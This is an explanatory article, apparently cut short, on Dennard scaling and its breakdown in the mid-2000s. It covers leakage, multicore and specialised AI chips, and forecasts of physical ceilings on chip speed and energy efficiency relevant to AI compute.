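# Dennard scaling, its breakdown, and forecasts of the limits on AI compute

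## The 1974 rules for shrinking transistors without more heat per area

Dennard scaling is a set of design rules for making transistors smaller without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM published the rules in 1974, and chip makers used them as a guide until they stopped working in the mid-2000s. The rules matter to AI forecasters because electricity is one possible limit on how much computing AI developers can run. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) credit Dennard scaling and Moore's law with decades of gains in energy efficiency. They cite estimates that computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years up to 2000, but only every 2.7 years afterwards. According to *AI energy use*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks power trends, AI hardware gets roughly 40 percent more efficient each year, but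 demand for computation is growing faster.

### The transistor as a switch

Almost all digital chips use one kind of transistor, the MOSFET (metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistor). It has two contacts in a piece of silicon, the source and the drain, with a short stretch of silicon between them called the channel. A third electrode, the gate, sits above the channel on a very thin insulating layer. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that reaches through the insulator into the silicon. When that voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, electrons fill the channel and current flows between source and drain. Below the threshold, the transistor is off, or nearly off.

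Switching uses energy because every gate and wire has some capacitance, so changing its voltage takes electric charge. Raising a capacitance C to the supply voltage V and returning it to zero turns CV² of energy into heat. Half is lost while the capacitance charges and half while it discharges (Kogge, 2018, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, lecture slides). Multiplying by the clock frequency f gives the dynamic power, CV²f. In a real chip only some of the transistors switch in a given cycle, typically about a tenth according to Ho and colleagues, so engineers multiply by that fraction as well. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, halving the voltage cuts the power to a quarter.

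Power density is the power a chip turns into heat per unit area, in watts per square millimetre. The higher it is, the harder the chip is to cool.

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and energy efficiency in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), which equals FLOP/s per watt. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 1,000 watts therefore delivers 10¹² FLOP/J.

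### Where the rules came from

The rules began as a way to make cheap memory. In 1970 IBM wanted something to fill the gap between slow magnetic disks and expensive main memory, at a cost of a thousandth of a cent per bit. That was about a thousand times less than main memory then cost, as Dennard's manager recalled decades later (Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*). Reaching that cost meant shrinking the features on a chip from about 5 micrometres to about 1.

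A transistor's source and drain are each surrounded by a depletion region, a zone of silicon empty of mobile charge. Engineers already knew that when the two contacts were closer than about 4 micrometres, these zones began to merge, the gate lost some of its control over the channel, and the threshold voltage dropped sharply. Dennard (1981) wrote that the general method came out of thinking about how to shrink those zones. Critchlow remembers the starting point a little differently. In his account, he and Dennard decided to scale down a transistor they already understood and hold its internal electric fields constant, so that the small device would be as reliable as the large one. Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen had the theory within days. When Dennard presented it at a conference in 1972 and mentioned an insulator 200 ångström (20 nanometres) thick, many in the audience laughed. Many engineers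 then put the practical minimum near 1,000 ångström.

### Deriving constant power density

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) gave the full account two years later in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They made three changes at once, all by the same scaling factor κ. They divided every length by κ, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the insulator. They also divided every voltage by κ, including the threshold voltage, and multiplied the doping (the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon under the channel) by κ.

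An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance. Both fall by κ, so the field at each corresponding point stays the same and the electrons move at the same speed as before. The doping is there to deal with the depletion regions. Their width varies with the square root of voltage over doping, and with voltage down by κ and doping up by κ the width shrinks by exactly κ, in step with everything else. (Part of the voltage across these regions is built into the silicon and does not shrink. The authors compensated by adjusting a separate bias voltage on the silicon.)

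The rest is arithmetic.

- **Current.** The current through a MOSFET is proportional to the channel's width over its length, times voltage squared, over insulator thickness. Width over length does not change. Voltage squared falls by κ², and the thinner insulator gives back one factor of κ, so the current falls by κ.
- **Capacitance.** This is proportional to area over thickness. Area falls by κ² and thickness by κ, which leaves a fall of κ.
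- **Delay.** A circuit switches when its current has moved a charge of C times V, which takes a time CV/I. The top of the fraction falls by κ² and the bottom by κ, so the delay falls by κ and the circuit can run κ times faster.
- **Power per circuit.** Voltage times current falls by κ².
- **Power density.** Each circuit uses κ² less power and takes up κ² less area. The ratio is 1.

The 1974 paper calculates power as voltage times current because circuits then drew current even while holding a value. Today's chips use CMOS, which pairs two complementary types of MOSFET so that a circuit draws power almost only while it switches. The formula for this switching power, called dynamic power, leads to the same result. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a National Research Council report on why computers had stopped getting faster at the old rate, calculates power density as the number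 of circuits per unit area times CV²f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is frequency. Scaling multiplies the number of circuits per unit area by κ², capacitance by 1/κ, voltage squared by 1/κ² and frequency by κ. These factors multiply to 1, so power density stays constant.

Energy per switching event falls fastest of all. It is CV², so it drops by κ³.

| Quantity | Factor | κ = 5 | κ = 1.4 |
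|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths, voltages, current, capacitance | 1/κ | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Doping | κ | 5 | 1.4 |
| Delay per circuit | 1/κ | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Area per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | 0.008 | 0.36 |
| Power density | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The test with κ = 5

Dennard and colleagues started from a transistor typical of commercial products at the time, with a channel 5 micrometres long, an insulator 1,000 ångström thick and a threshold of about 2 volts. They divided these values by five to get a channel of 1 micrometre, an insulator of 200 ångström and a threshold of 0.4 volts. The maximum drain voltage fell from 12 to 15 volts to about 3 volts. With this scaling, a chip of the same size can hold 25 times as many circuits, each five times faster, at the same total power.

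They then built both transistors and measured how current varied with voltage. With the small device's voltage and current scales reduced by a factor of five, the two sets of curves looked almost the same, and the threshold voltage had fallen by a factor of five, as predicted. The researchers thought the exact match in current was partly luck, since they did not know the channel length precisely. Better data from larger devices on the same chip showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon.

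The experiment confirmed the rules for single transistors at one value of κ, but the figures for delay and power in whole circuits were projections. In 1975, Dennard's group provided evidence from a complete chip by scaling an existing 8-kilobit memory chip from 3.75 to 1.25 micrometres. The smaller chip worked, although Critchlow notes that the group first had to develop a new etching process, because the old ones could make single transistors that small but couldn't pack them tightly.

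Even in 1974, Dennard and his colleagues did not follow their own rules exactly. Their preferred device, the "ion-implanted" transistor of the paper's title, used a beam of ions to place the doping at a chosen depth. This let them use a 350-ångström insulator, which was easier to manufacture, and run the transistor at 4 volts. They expected it to have about the same speed and power as the strictly scaled version.

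### One generation with κ = 1.4

The industry always shrank transistors in smaller steps than the 1974 paper's factor of five. The scaling factor κ was typically 1.4 per generation, according to the National Research Council, so a factor of five took a little under five generations.

Under ideal scaling, one such step fits about twice as many transistors into the same area (1.4² is 1.96) and runs them 1.4 times faster, while the chip gives off the same heat. The energy per switching event falls by a factor of about 2.7. This drop matters most for AI compute because, if an arithmetic operation needs a fixed number of switching events, FLOP/J rises by the same factor with no change to the chip's design.

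Kogge puts a generation at two to three years. At that pace, FLOP/J would double every 1.4 to 2.1 years, a range that includes the historical doubling time of 1.5 years up to 2000. This agreement deserves limited weight because the historical series begins in 1946, before transistors existed.

### What does not scale

Dennard and colleagues noted two weaknesses in their rules. The first is that some current still flows when the gate voltage is below the transistor's threshold. This current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, but the rate depends on temperature, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get across. Temperature does not scale down with the device. For modern transistors, the National Research Council gives a rule of thumb that the current falls by a factor of ten for each 100 millivolts. At that rate, lowering the gate voltage from a threshold of 2 volts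 to zero could cut the current tenfold twenty times, compared with four times from a threshold of 0.4 volts.

Dennard and his colleagues considered dividing the temperature by κ too, which for κ = 5 would mean cooling a room-temperature chip to about 60 kelvin. They rejected the idea, partly because electrons move more easily in cold silicon and the rule for current would no longer hold. For devices that had to work at room temperature, they wrote, "one must accept the fact" that this behaviour does not scale. In 1974 it worried them mainly for memory circuits, which need very low leakage (current through a transistor that is meant to be off), but leakage eventually stopped voltages from falling.

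Wires are the other weakness. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. Length falls by a factor of κ and area by κ², so resistance rises by κ. Capacitance falls by κ, so the product of resistance and capacitance, which sets how quickly a signal travels along the wire, does not change. Wires therefore become slower relative to the transistors, which are now κ times faster.

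Thinner wires cause two further problems. The voltage lost along a supply line grows by a factor of κ relative to the lower supply voltage. The current per unit of cross-section also grows by a factor of κ, which can make the wire less reliable. Dennard and his colleagues suggested widening the power lines and avoiding doped silicon for signal lines. Their figures assume that each wire gets shorter along with everything else. A wire that crosses a whole chip of fixed size stays the same length, and in Kogge's tables its delay grows by a factor of κ² unless designers add amplifying circuits along the way.

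### Moore's law and rising clock speeds

Moore's law, which is often confused with Dennard scaling, describes the number of components on a chip and their cost, not how much power they use. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled each year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In a short passage on heat in the 1965 paper, Moore noted that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area, but he gave no rule for the voltage.

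From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, the industry kept its supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work with old ones, and transistor counts kept rising. The Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* therefore goes too far in arguing that counts could not have kept growing without the 1974 rules because chips would have melted. If the voltage stays fixed and the clock speeds up as much as the faster transistors allow, power density rises by κ³ with each step. The switch to CMOS delayed the heat problem. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar chip in the older technology. Voltage began to track feature size only in the mid-1990s, and the close relationship ended a few generations later.

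Clock speeds rose faster than either trend explains. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, at up to 740 kilohertz. By 1998 experimental processors had reached 1 gigahertz. Critchlow estimates that clock frequency grew about 3,000-fold in 25 years and that better transistors account for roughly a hundredfold of it. The remaining factor of 30 came from better circuits and processor designs, which used the growing supply of transistors. One important method was pipelining, in which designers broke each instruction into more, shorter steps so that less had to happen in each clock cycle.

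Ideal scaling allows 1.4 times the clock speed per generation at constant power density. Designers were roughly doubling it each generation, and the extra speed produced more heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density rose about thirtyfold, and by the early 2000s processors were becoming difficult to cool cheaply.

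## Why the rules failed in the mid-2000s, and the move to multicore and AI chips

The 1974 rules failed because of leakage current. Each generation needed a lower threshold voltage, and each reduction multiplied the leakage. By about 2004, leakage used so much power that cutting the voltage further would have made fast chips hotter instead of cooler. Chip makers largely stopped lowering the voltage, and from then on each reduction in transistor size added heat per unit of area unless designers gave something up.

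### How leakage stopped the voltage from falling

How steeply leakage falls as the gate voltage drops depends on kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts. Multiplying by the natural logarithm of 10 gives 60 millivolts, the smallest change in gate voltage that can change the current tenfold in a conventional transistor. Real transistors need more because the gate never controls the channel perfectly, so the rule of thumb is 100 millivolts. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) also uses this figure for hot chips.

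The small transistor from 1974 had a threshold of 0.4 volts. Scaling it by one more generation, with κ = 1.4, lowers the threshold by 114 millivolts, to 0.29 volts. If leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops, each transistor leaks about 80 times as much. If the tenfold rise takes 100 millivolts, the increase is only about 14-fold, but that transistor leaked far more to begin with. A second generation lowers the threshold to 0.20 volts and raises the leakage per transistor to between about 90 and 1,800 times its original level, while the number of transistors in the same area has quadrupled.

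For decades leakage was too small for such factors to matter. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage was about 0.01 percent of dynamic power when features were 1 micrometre across, and roughly 10 percent at 100 nanometres. It became a serious problem in the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004. (Engineers name each generation after a length that once matched a real feature on the chip.) Supply voltages were then 1 to 1.2 volts.

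Lowering the supply voltage alone makes circuits slow, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold voltage too preserves the speed but raises leakage. At 90 nanometres, the two effects had come into balance. Dennard and colleagues concluded in 2006 that lowering both voltages for the next generation would use more total power, at a given speed, than leaving them unchanged.

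Horowitz and colleagues treat the threshold voltage as a design choice that can minimise total power, and report that the best choice leaves leakage at about 30 percent of dynamic power. Much of the leakage in fast chips was therefore deliberate. For a 90-nanometre circuit, they calculate a best threshold of 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply, 189 millivolts with a 0.7-volt supply, and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. The best threshold rises as the supply voltage falls, which is the opposite of what the 1974 rules required.

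Chip engineers expected this. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi with a section on why the threshold cannot scale. According to the comment, the main uncertainty was whether anyone would find a way around the problem.

A separate leak ran through the gate's insulator. The rules thin this layer along with everything else, and by the early 2000s it was only a few atoms thick, so electrons could tunnel through it. Shape of Code puts the onset of significant leakage at fewer than seven atoms. Manufacturers solved this problem by replacing silicon dioxide with "high-k" materials such as hafnium oxide, starting in 2007. (This k measures how strongly an insulator transmits the gate's influence and is unrelated to the scaling factor κ.) A thicker layer of such a material gives the gate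 the same control and lets fewer electrons through. The new insulator did not change the 60-millivolt limit, which comes from temperature.

### One generation with the voltage fixed

With the voltage stuck, the κ = 1.4 generation still fits twice as many transistors in the same area, each with 1.4 times less capacitance. But V² no longer halves, so the energy per switching event falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.7.

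| Change in one generation (κ = 1.4) | Ideal scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switching event | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power density | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If the clock still speeds up by a factor of 1.4 each generation, power density doubles. Dennard and colleagues get the same rate, a fourfold rise over two generations. This is slower than the κ³ growth of the 5-volt era, when stronger electric fields let clock speed rise by κ². By 2006 they expected other effects, such as electrical resistance in the transistor's contacts, to cancel the extra speed from stronger fields.

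Even if clock frequency stays constant, power density grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Horowitz and colleagues list three ways for designers to handle this increase: keep lowering the voltage, but more slowly than before; let a smaller share of the transistors switch at any moment; or make the chips smaller.

### Clock speeds stop rising

In May 2004, Intel cancelled two processors in development, code-named Tejas and Jayhawk, after acknowledging that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to a New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). In July it postponed a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 to early 2005, and on 14 October it cancelled the chip. Intel gave no specific reason, but an analyst blamed power and heat (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). An Intel spokesman quoted in *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*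 said the company could make such a chip but needed more resources to do so in high volume. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) attributes the decision to power density that would have required awkward cooling. That explanation is probably right, given what Intel had admitted in May.

The cancellation ended a long rise in clock speeds. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* puts the increase at more than 750 times in 25 years, from 5 megahertz in 1979 to 3.8 gigahertz. Many observers expected only a pause. The Register (2004) wrote that Intel would probably pass 4 gigahertz in 2006. The industry's official roadmap had at first predicted 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation, but Markov reports that actual processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. AI chips run slower still. Nvidia's H100, an AI data-centre processor released in 2022, has a clock speed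 of 1.83 gigahertz, less than half that of the fastest Pentium 4.

### Multicore processors

Intel moved the Tejas and Jayhawk engineers to dual-core chips, which put two complete processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon. eWeek reported that Intel planned to have dual-core chips across its whole range by the end of 2005. IBM and Sun had already adopted dual-core designs.

Extra cores save energy because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. If two cores at half the clock speed replace one fast core, and the slower clock lets the voltage drop by a fifth, they do the same work per second using 0.8², or 64 percent, of the dynamic power. Dennard and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a modest cut in voltage would let designers fit four times as many cores on a chip by the 32-nanometre generation, each about 32 percent faster, with no increase in total power.

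That estimate assumed that manufacturers could control the threshold voltage much more tightly. Thresholds varied by about 100 millivolts from chip to chip, and this variation alone doubled the energy per operation, because designers had to allow for both the leakiest and the slowest chips. Memory circuits also became unreliable at low voltage.

The gain from multiple cores also depends on the software. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from N cores as 1/((1 − f) + f/N), where f is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. A program that is 95 percent parallel can never run more than 20 times faster, however many cores it uses.

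### Slower gains in energy efficiency

Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey had found that the energy efficiency of computers doubled roughly every year and a half over six decades, a trend that MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) calls "Koomey's law". When he reanalyzed the data for the years after 2000, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years, close to the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues cite. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling and adds that data from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fall almost exactly on the slower trend. Efficiency grows about 100-fold in a decade at the old rate and about 14-fold at the new one.

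These figures are for computers running at full load. Efficiency in typical use, which for most computers includes long idle periods, improved faster, but that does little for AI developers who keep their chips busy.

The slower rate is still faster than shrinking alone would deliver at a fixed voltage. Shrinking alone would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.4 per generation, which doubles it only every four to six years when generations are two to three years apart. The rest of the improvement had to come from better designs and the small voltage cuts that were still possible.

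Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2000, Markov to about 2004 and Shape of Code to 2007. These dates fit different stages of one process, in which voltage cuts slowed first, then the 4-gigahertz chip failed, and then clock speeds levelled off.

### Two forecasts from the power problem

In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, gave the best-known warning about rising power density. He told a circuit-design conference that if the trend continued at the same pace, processors would match the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005, a rocket nozzle by 2010 and the surface of the sun by 2015.

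Chips did not reach the power density of the sun's surface, which radiates about 63 watts per square millimetre. The four cores of a 2008 Intel processor used 125 watts on 111 square millimetres, or 1.1 watts per square millimetre, and the H100 uses about 0.9. Gelsinger's arithmetic was sound, and he was right to warn that designs had to change. But he was describing a trend that no company could continue, and Intel abandoned it within four years.

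Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, asked how far extra cores could replace faster ones. They defined dark silicon as the part of a chip that must stay switched off to keep within the power limit. The idea also reached people concerned with AI forecasting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, interviewed Esmaeilzadeh in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013).

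The study combined three models. The first projected the size, speed and power of transistors down to the 8-nanometre generation, using either the industry's roadmap or a more cautious set of assumptions. The second used data on real processors to find the least power and area a core needs for a given speed. The third calculated how fast different arrangements of cores would run twelve parallel benchmark programs. The researchers held the cores to the 125 watts and 111 square millimetres of the 2008 Intel chip. For each generation, they added cores until they ran out of area or power, or until doubling the number of cores raised speed by less than 10 percent, and they counted any leftover area as dark.

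With the roadmap's numbers, 21 percent of the core area would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speed-up by 2024 would be 7.9 times, compared with 32 times from five doublings. With the cautious numbers, the speed-up would be 3.7 times.

Power was only part of the reason, because even with a limit of 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs gained no more than tenfold. Too little of their work could run in parallel. By contrast, for ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into many independent pieces, the best 8-nanometre design had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent dark silicon. Neural networks, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, are closer to ray tracing than to the benchmark programs.

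Within months, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar disputed the conclusion in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011). One alternative to switching cores off is to run them all more slowly, which Markov calls "dim silicon". Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors did not recommend half-idle chips either, and later wrote that smaller chips were more likely.

The forecast was partly right. The roadmap scenario included a clock of almost 12 gigahertz at 8 nanometres, and no commercial processor has come close, so the cautious scenario seems to be the better guide to single cores. Chip makers also did not stay within 125 watts. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) describes server processors with up to 288 cores and power limits of 500 watts, and AI chips that draw more than 1,000 watts. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues were wrong to warn that Moore's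 law might end within three to five years, as the H100's 80 billion transistors show. But they also argued that only very different designs could restore the old pace, and AI chips support that argument.

### What FinFETs repaired

Starting with the 22-nanometre generation, manufacturers switched to FinFETs, transistors in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around it instead of lying flat on top. The gate controls the channel from several sides, so less current leaks when the transistor is off, and transistors differ less from one another.

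Leakage did not overtake dynamic power before the end of the 2000s, although roadmaps from early in that decade had projected that it would. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement that put leakage below 2 percent of a processor's energy use. FinFETs were only part of the reason, since high-k insulators had already reduced gate leakage and designers had learned to cut the power to idle blocks.

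FinFETs did not remove the lower limit on supply voltage. At room temperature, a transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold cut in leakage current, and the FinFET's better control only brings it closer to that limit. Eight generations of ideal scaling, from 90 to 5 nanometres, would have reduced the supply voltage from 1.1 volts to about 0.07. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) presents a 5-nanometre test chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts.

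Lowering that chip's voltage from 1.05 to 0.46 volts also cuts its maximum clock speed from 1,760 to 152 megahertz. Switching energy falls about fivefold, but speed falls almost twelvefold, so a buyer would need about twelve chips to do the work of one at the higher voltage. In practice, the voltage floor is therefore partly economic. Markov puts the physical limit for simple circuits near 0.2 volts, but few customers would buy the many slow chips needed to work at that voltage.

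### Why specialised chips save energy

The energy of a calculation is the number of switching events it needs times the energy of each. Once CV² was falling only slowly, designers could still reduce the number of events, because many of the events in a general-purpose processor are overhead. A CPU (central processing unit, the main processor in an ordinary computer) has to fetch each instruction, decode it, schedule it and collect the numbers it refers to. Dally gives about 250 picojoules for one instruction on an ARM processor and 0.032 picojoules for the 16-bit addition it might carry out, so more than 99.9 percent of the energy goes to overhead.

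GPUs (graphics processing units) have simpler control circuits, but the problem remains. In Dally's figures for Nvidia's chips, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data uses about 30 picojoules. When the instruction multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds a third, the arithmetic itself uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 2,000 percent of the arithmetic energy. A matrix instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. This reduces the overhead to 27 percent of the arithmetic energy (Dally lists 22 percent, which appears to be a share of the total). The total energy per unit of arithmetic falls about 16-fold with no change to the transistors or their voltage.

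Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) takes this further. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so each number fetched from memory is used in many operations. *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) reports that control circuits take up 30 percent of the silicon in an Intel CPU core but 2 percent in the second-generation TPU. However, a systolic array is of little use for work other than matrix arithmetic.

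Lower precision reduces the energy used by the arithmetic itself. The usual method of multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures for a 45-nanometre process, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, a ratio close to the 16 expected from squaring the fourfold difference in bits.

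| Operation (45 nm process) | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Multiply, 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 |
| Multiply, 16-bit floating point | 1.1 |
| Multiply, 32-bit floating point | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from off-chip memory | 640 |

As the last two rows show, moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. Shorter numbers reduce that energy too, because each one has fewer bits to move. Energy use also varies between formats of the same length. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) cites an estimate from the TPU's designers that bfloat16, a 16-bit format that gives up some precision for a wider range, uses 1.5 times less energy than the standard 16-bit format. Neural networks tolerate this loss of precision much better than most scientific software does.

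Dally breaks down a thousandfold rise in the speed of Nvidia's chips at running trained models between 2012 and 2023. Number formats account for a factor of about 16, complex instructions for 12.5, the move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre transistors for 2.5, and skipping zeros for 2. Better manufacturing therefore contributed much less than number formats or complex instructions. The comparison favours the newer chips because it counts 8-bit operations as equal to the 32-bit operations of 2012. It also measures speed without accounting for power use, although the H100 draws 700 watts.

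Some of these savings can be made only once. Overhead is already down to 27 percent of the useful arithmetic, so removing all of it would gain less than a factor of 1.3, and number formats have few bits left to remove. Hennessy describes ordinary CPUs in his slides as having "flatlined" since about 2012, and he thinks designers of specialised chips have already taken most of the easy gains.

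## Forecasts of a physical ceiling on chip performance and efficiency

Transistors cannot become smaller than atoms, and every operation on an ordinary chip turns some energy into heat. AI forecasters have tried to estimate from such facts where chips will stop improving. Some estimates are for a chip's speed or price, and others are for the number of operations it can perform per joule.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, known as "Bio Anchors", required a forecast of the price of computation through 2100. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) breaks down the 144-fold improvement she thought the next 20 years might bring: only a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 8 from cheaper production and longer product lifetimes.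 In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that her forecast for FLOP per dollar had been close so far, but that her forecast for algorithmic progress was far too low, at 30 percent a year against an actual rate of about 200 percent.

### A plateau in GPU speed by 2035

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they looked for the features that best explain peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). They left out tensor cores, the units in Nvidia's chips that do matrix arithmetic. They kept two of 21 candidate features, transistor size and number of cores, which together explain 95 percent of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale.

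The final model omits clock speed because it had barely risen for years, the dataset lacked it for about half the chips, and including it did not improve the model. Clock speed would have been hard to leave out of a model fitted to data from the 1990s.

In the fitted equation, doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 1.89 times faster. Halving the transistor size with the same number of cores makes it only 1.32 times faster, so smaller transistors matter mainly because they leave room for more cores. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended both trends until each reached a limit. They set the minimum possible transistor size at 0.7 nanometres, a little more than the width of a silicon atom, and put most of the probability for the limit below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, but the lowest number in the data was already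 600,000 per core. In a thousand simulated runs, the median year for reaching the limit on transistor size was 2030, and the median for the limit on transistors per core was 2033. They forecast that performance would plateau at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, starting between 2027 and 2035.

They took transistor size from the names of chip generations, which had tracked the smallest real dimension well in the past. But the names are an unreliable basis for predicting a physical limit, because neighbouring gates in the "3-nanometre" generation are still about 48 nanometres apart.

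Nvidia lists 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of FP32 for Rubin, its current AI chip. This is just inside the range predicted for the ceiling, a year before the earliest predicted plateau. The forecast will fail only if FP32 speed rises by another factor of eight. The comparison slightly favours Rubin, because a Rubin GPU is a package of 12 chips including memory, whereas the forecast assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size.

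AI developers no longer depend on FP32 arithmetic, which is a bigger problem for the forecast. With its matrix units, Rubin reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ at 4 bits, about 30 and 270 times its FP32 speed. FP32 speed could level off when predicted with little effect on AI training.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not model heat explicitly, although some of the size limits they drew on take it into account. They also cite the writer Veedrac, who argued in 2021 that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack layers of transistors. With voltage and clock speed fixed, however, a 20-fold rise in density (κ of about 4.5) would raise power density about 4.5-fold.

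### The least energy an operation can take

Ho and colleagues tackled energy directly in 2023. They asked how many operations per joule CMOS chips could ever deliver, and wrote the energy of one operation as the sum of two costs:

E = Q_S·N_T + C_L·L·N·V²

The first term is the energy per transistor switch times the number of transistors that switch. The second is the energy used to charge the wires between them, which depends on the wires' capacitance per unit length, their average length, the number charged, and the square of the supply voltage. Efficiency is 1/E. The estimate assumes 4-bit arithmetic because low precision gives the most optimistic ceiling.

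| Quantity | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 0.03 to 1 attojoule | 33 |
| Transistors switched per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 100 |
| Wire capacitance per length, C_L | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | 10 |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 15 |
| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 100 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 6 (36 when squared) |

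The range for Q_S is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. The limit is kT ln 2, or 0.0029 attojoules at 300 kelvin (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). The paper gives 0.004 because it omits the ln 2, but this error doesn't affect the result. Thermal motion would keep flipping a bit held with so little energy, so the paper uses a range of 10 to 350 times the limit.

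For N_T they counted the transistors in a minimal 4-bit multiplier, which has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. The total is 368, which they reduced to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole often saves a few. About a tenth of these switch in a given cycle, which gives the lower end of 30. For the upper end they started from the full 368 and added ten times as many transistors for control circuits. Such an overhead seems realistic, because the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

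The wire estimates are more speculative. Capacitance per centimetre stayed at about 2 picofarads in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 roadmap projected no fall through 2037, yet the optimistic end of Ho and colleagues' range is a tenth of that. They set wire length at five times the spacing between gates, and let that spacing shrink from the 38 nanometres projected for 2037 to as little as 2.5 nanometres. They counted mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit, so the estimates largely omit the energy used to fetch numbers from memory.

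### Why the result depends on voltage

Lowering the supply voltage alone from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts the energy lost in wires 36-fold. No other physical property in the model has such a large effect. The number of wires varies more, but it mostly reflects how much control circuitry a designer needs. With everything else at the middle of its range, wires alone would limit a 0.6-volt chip to about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

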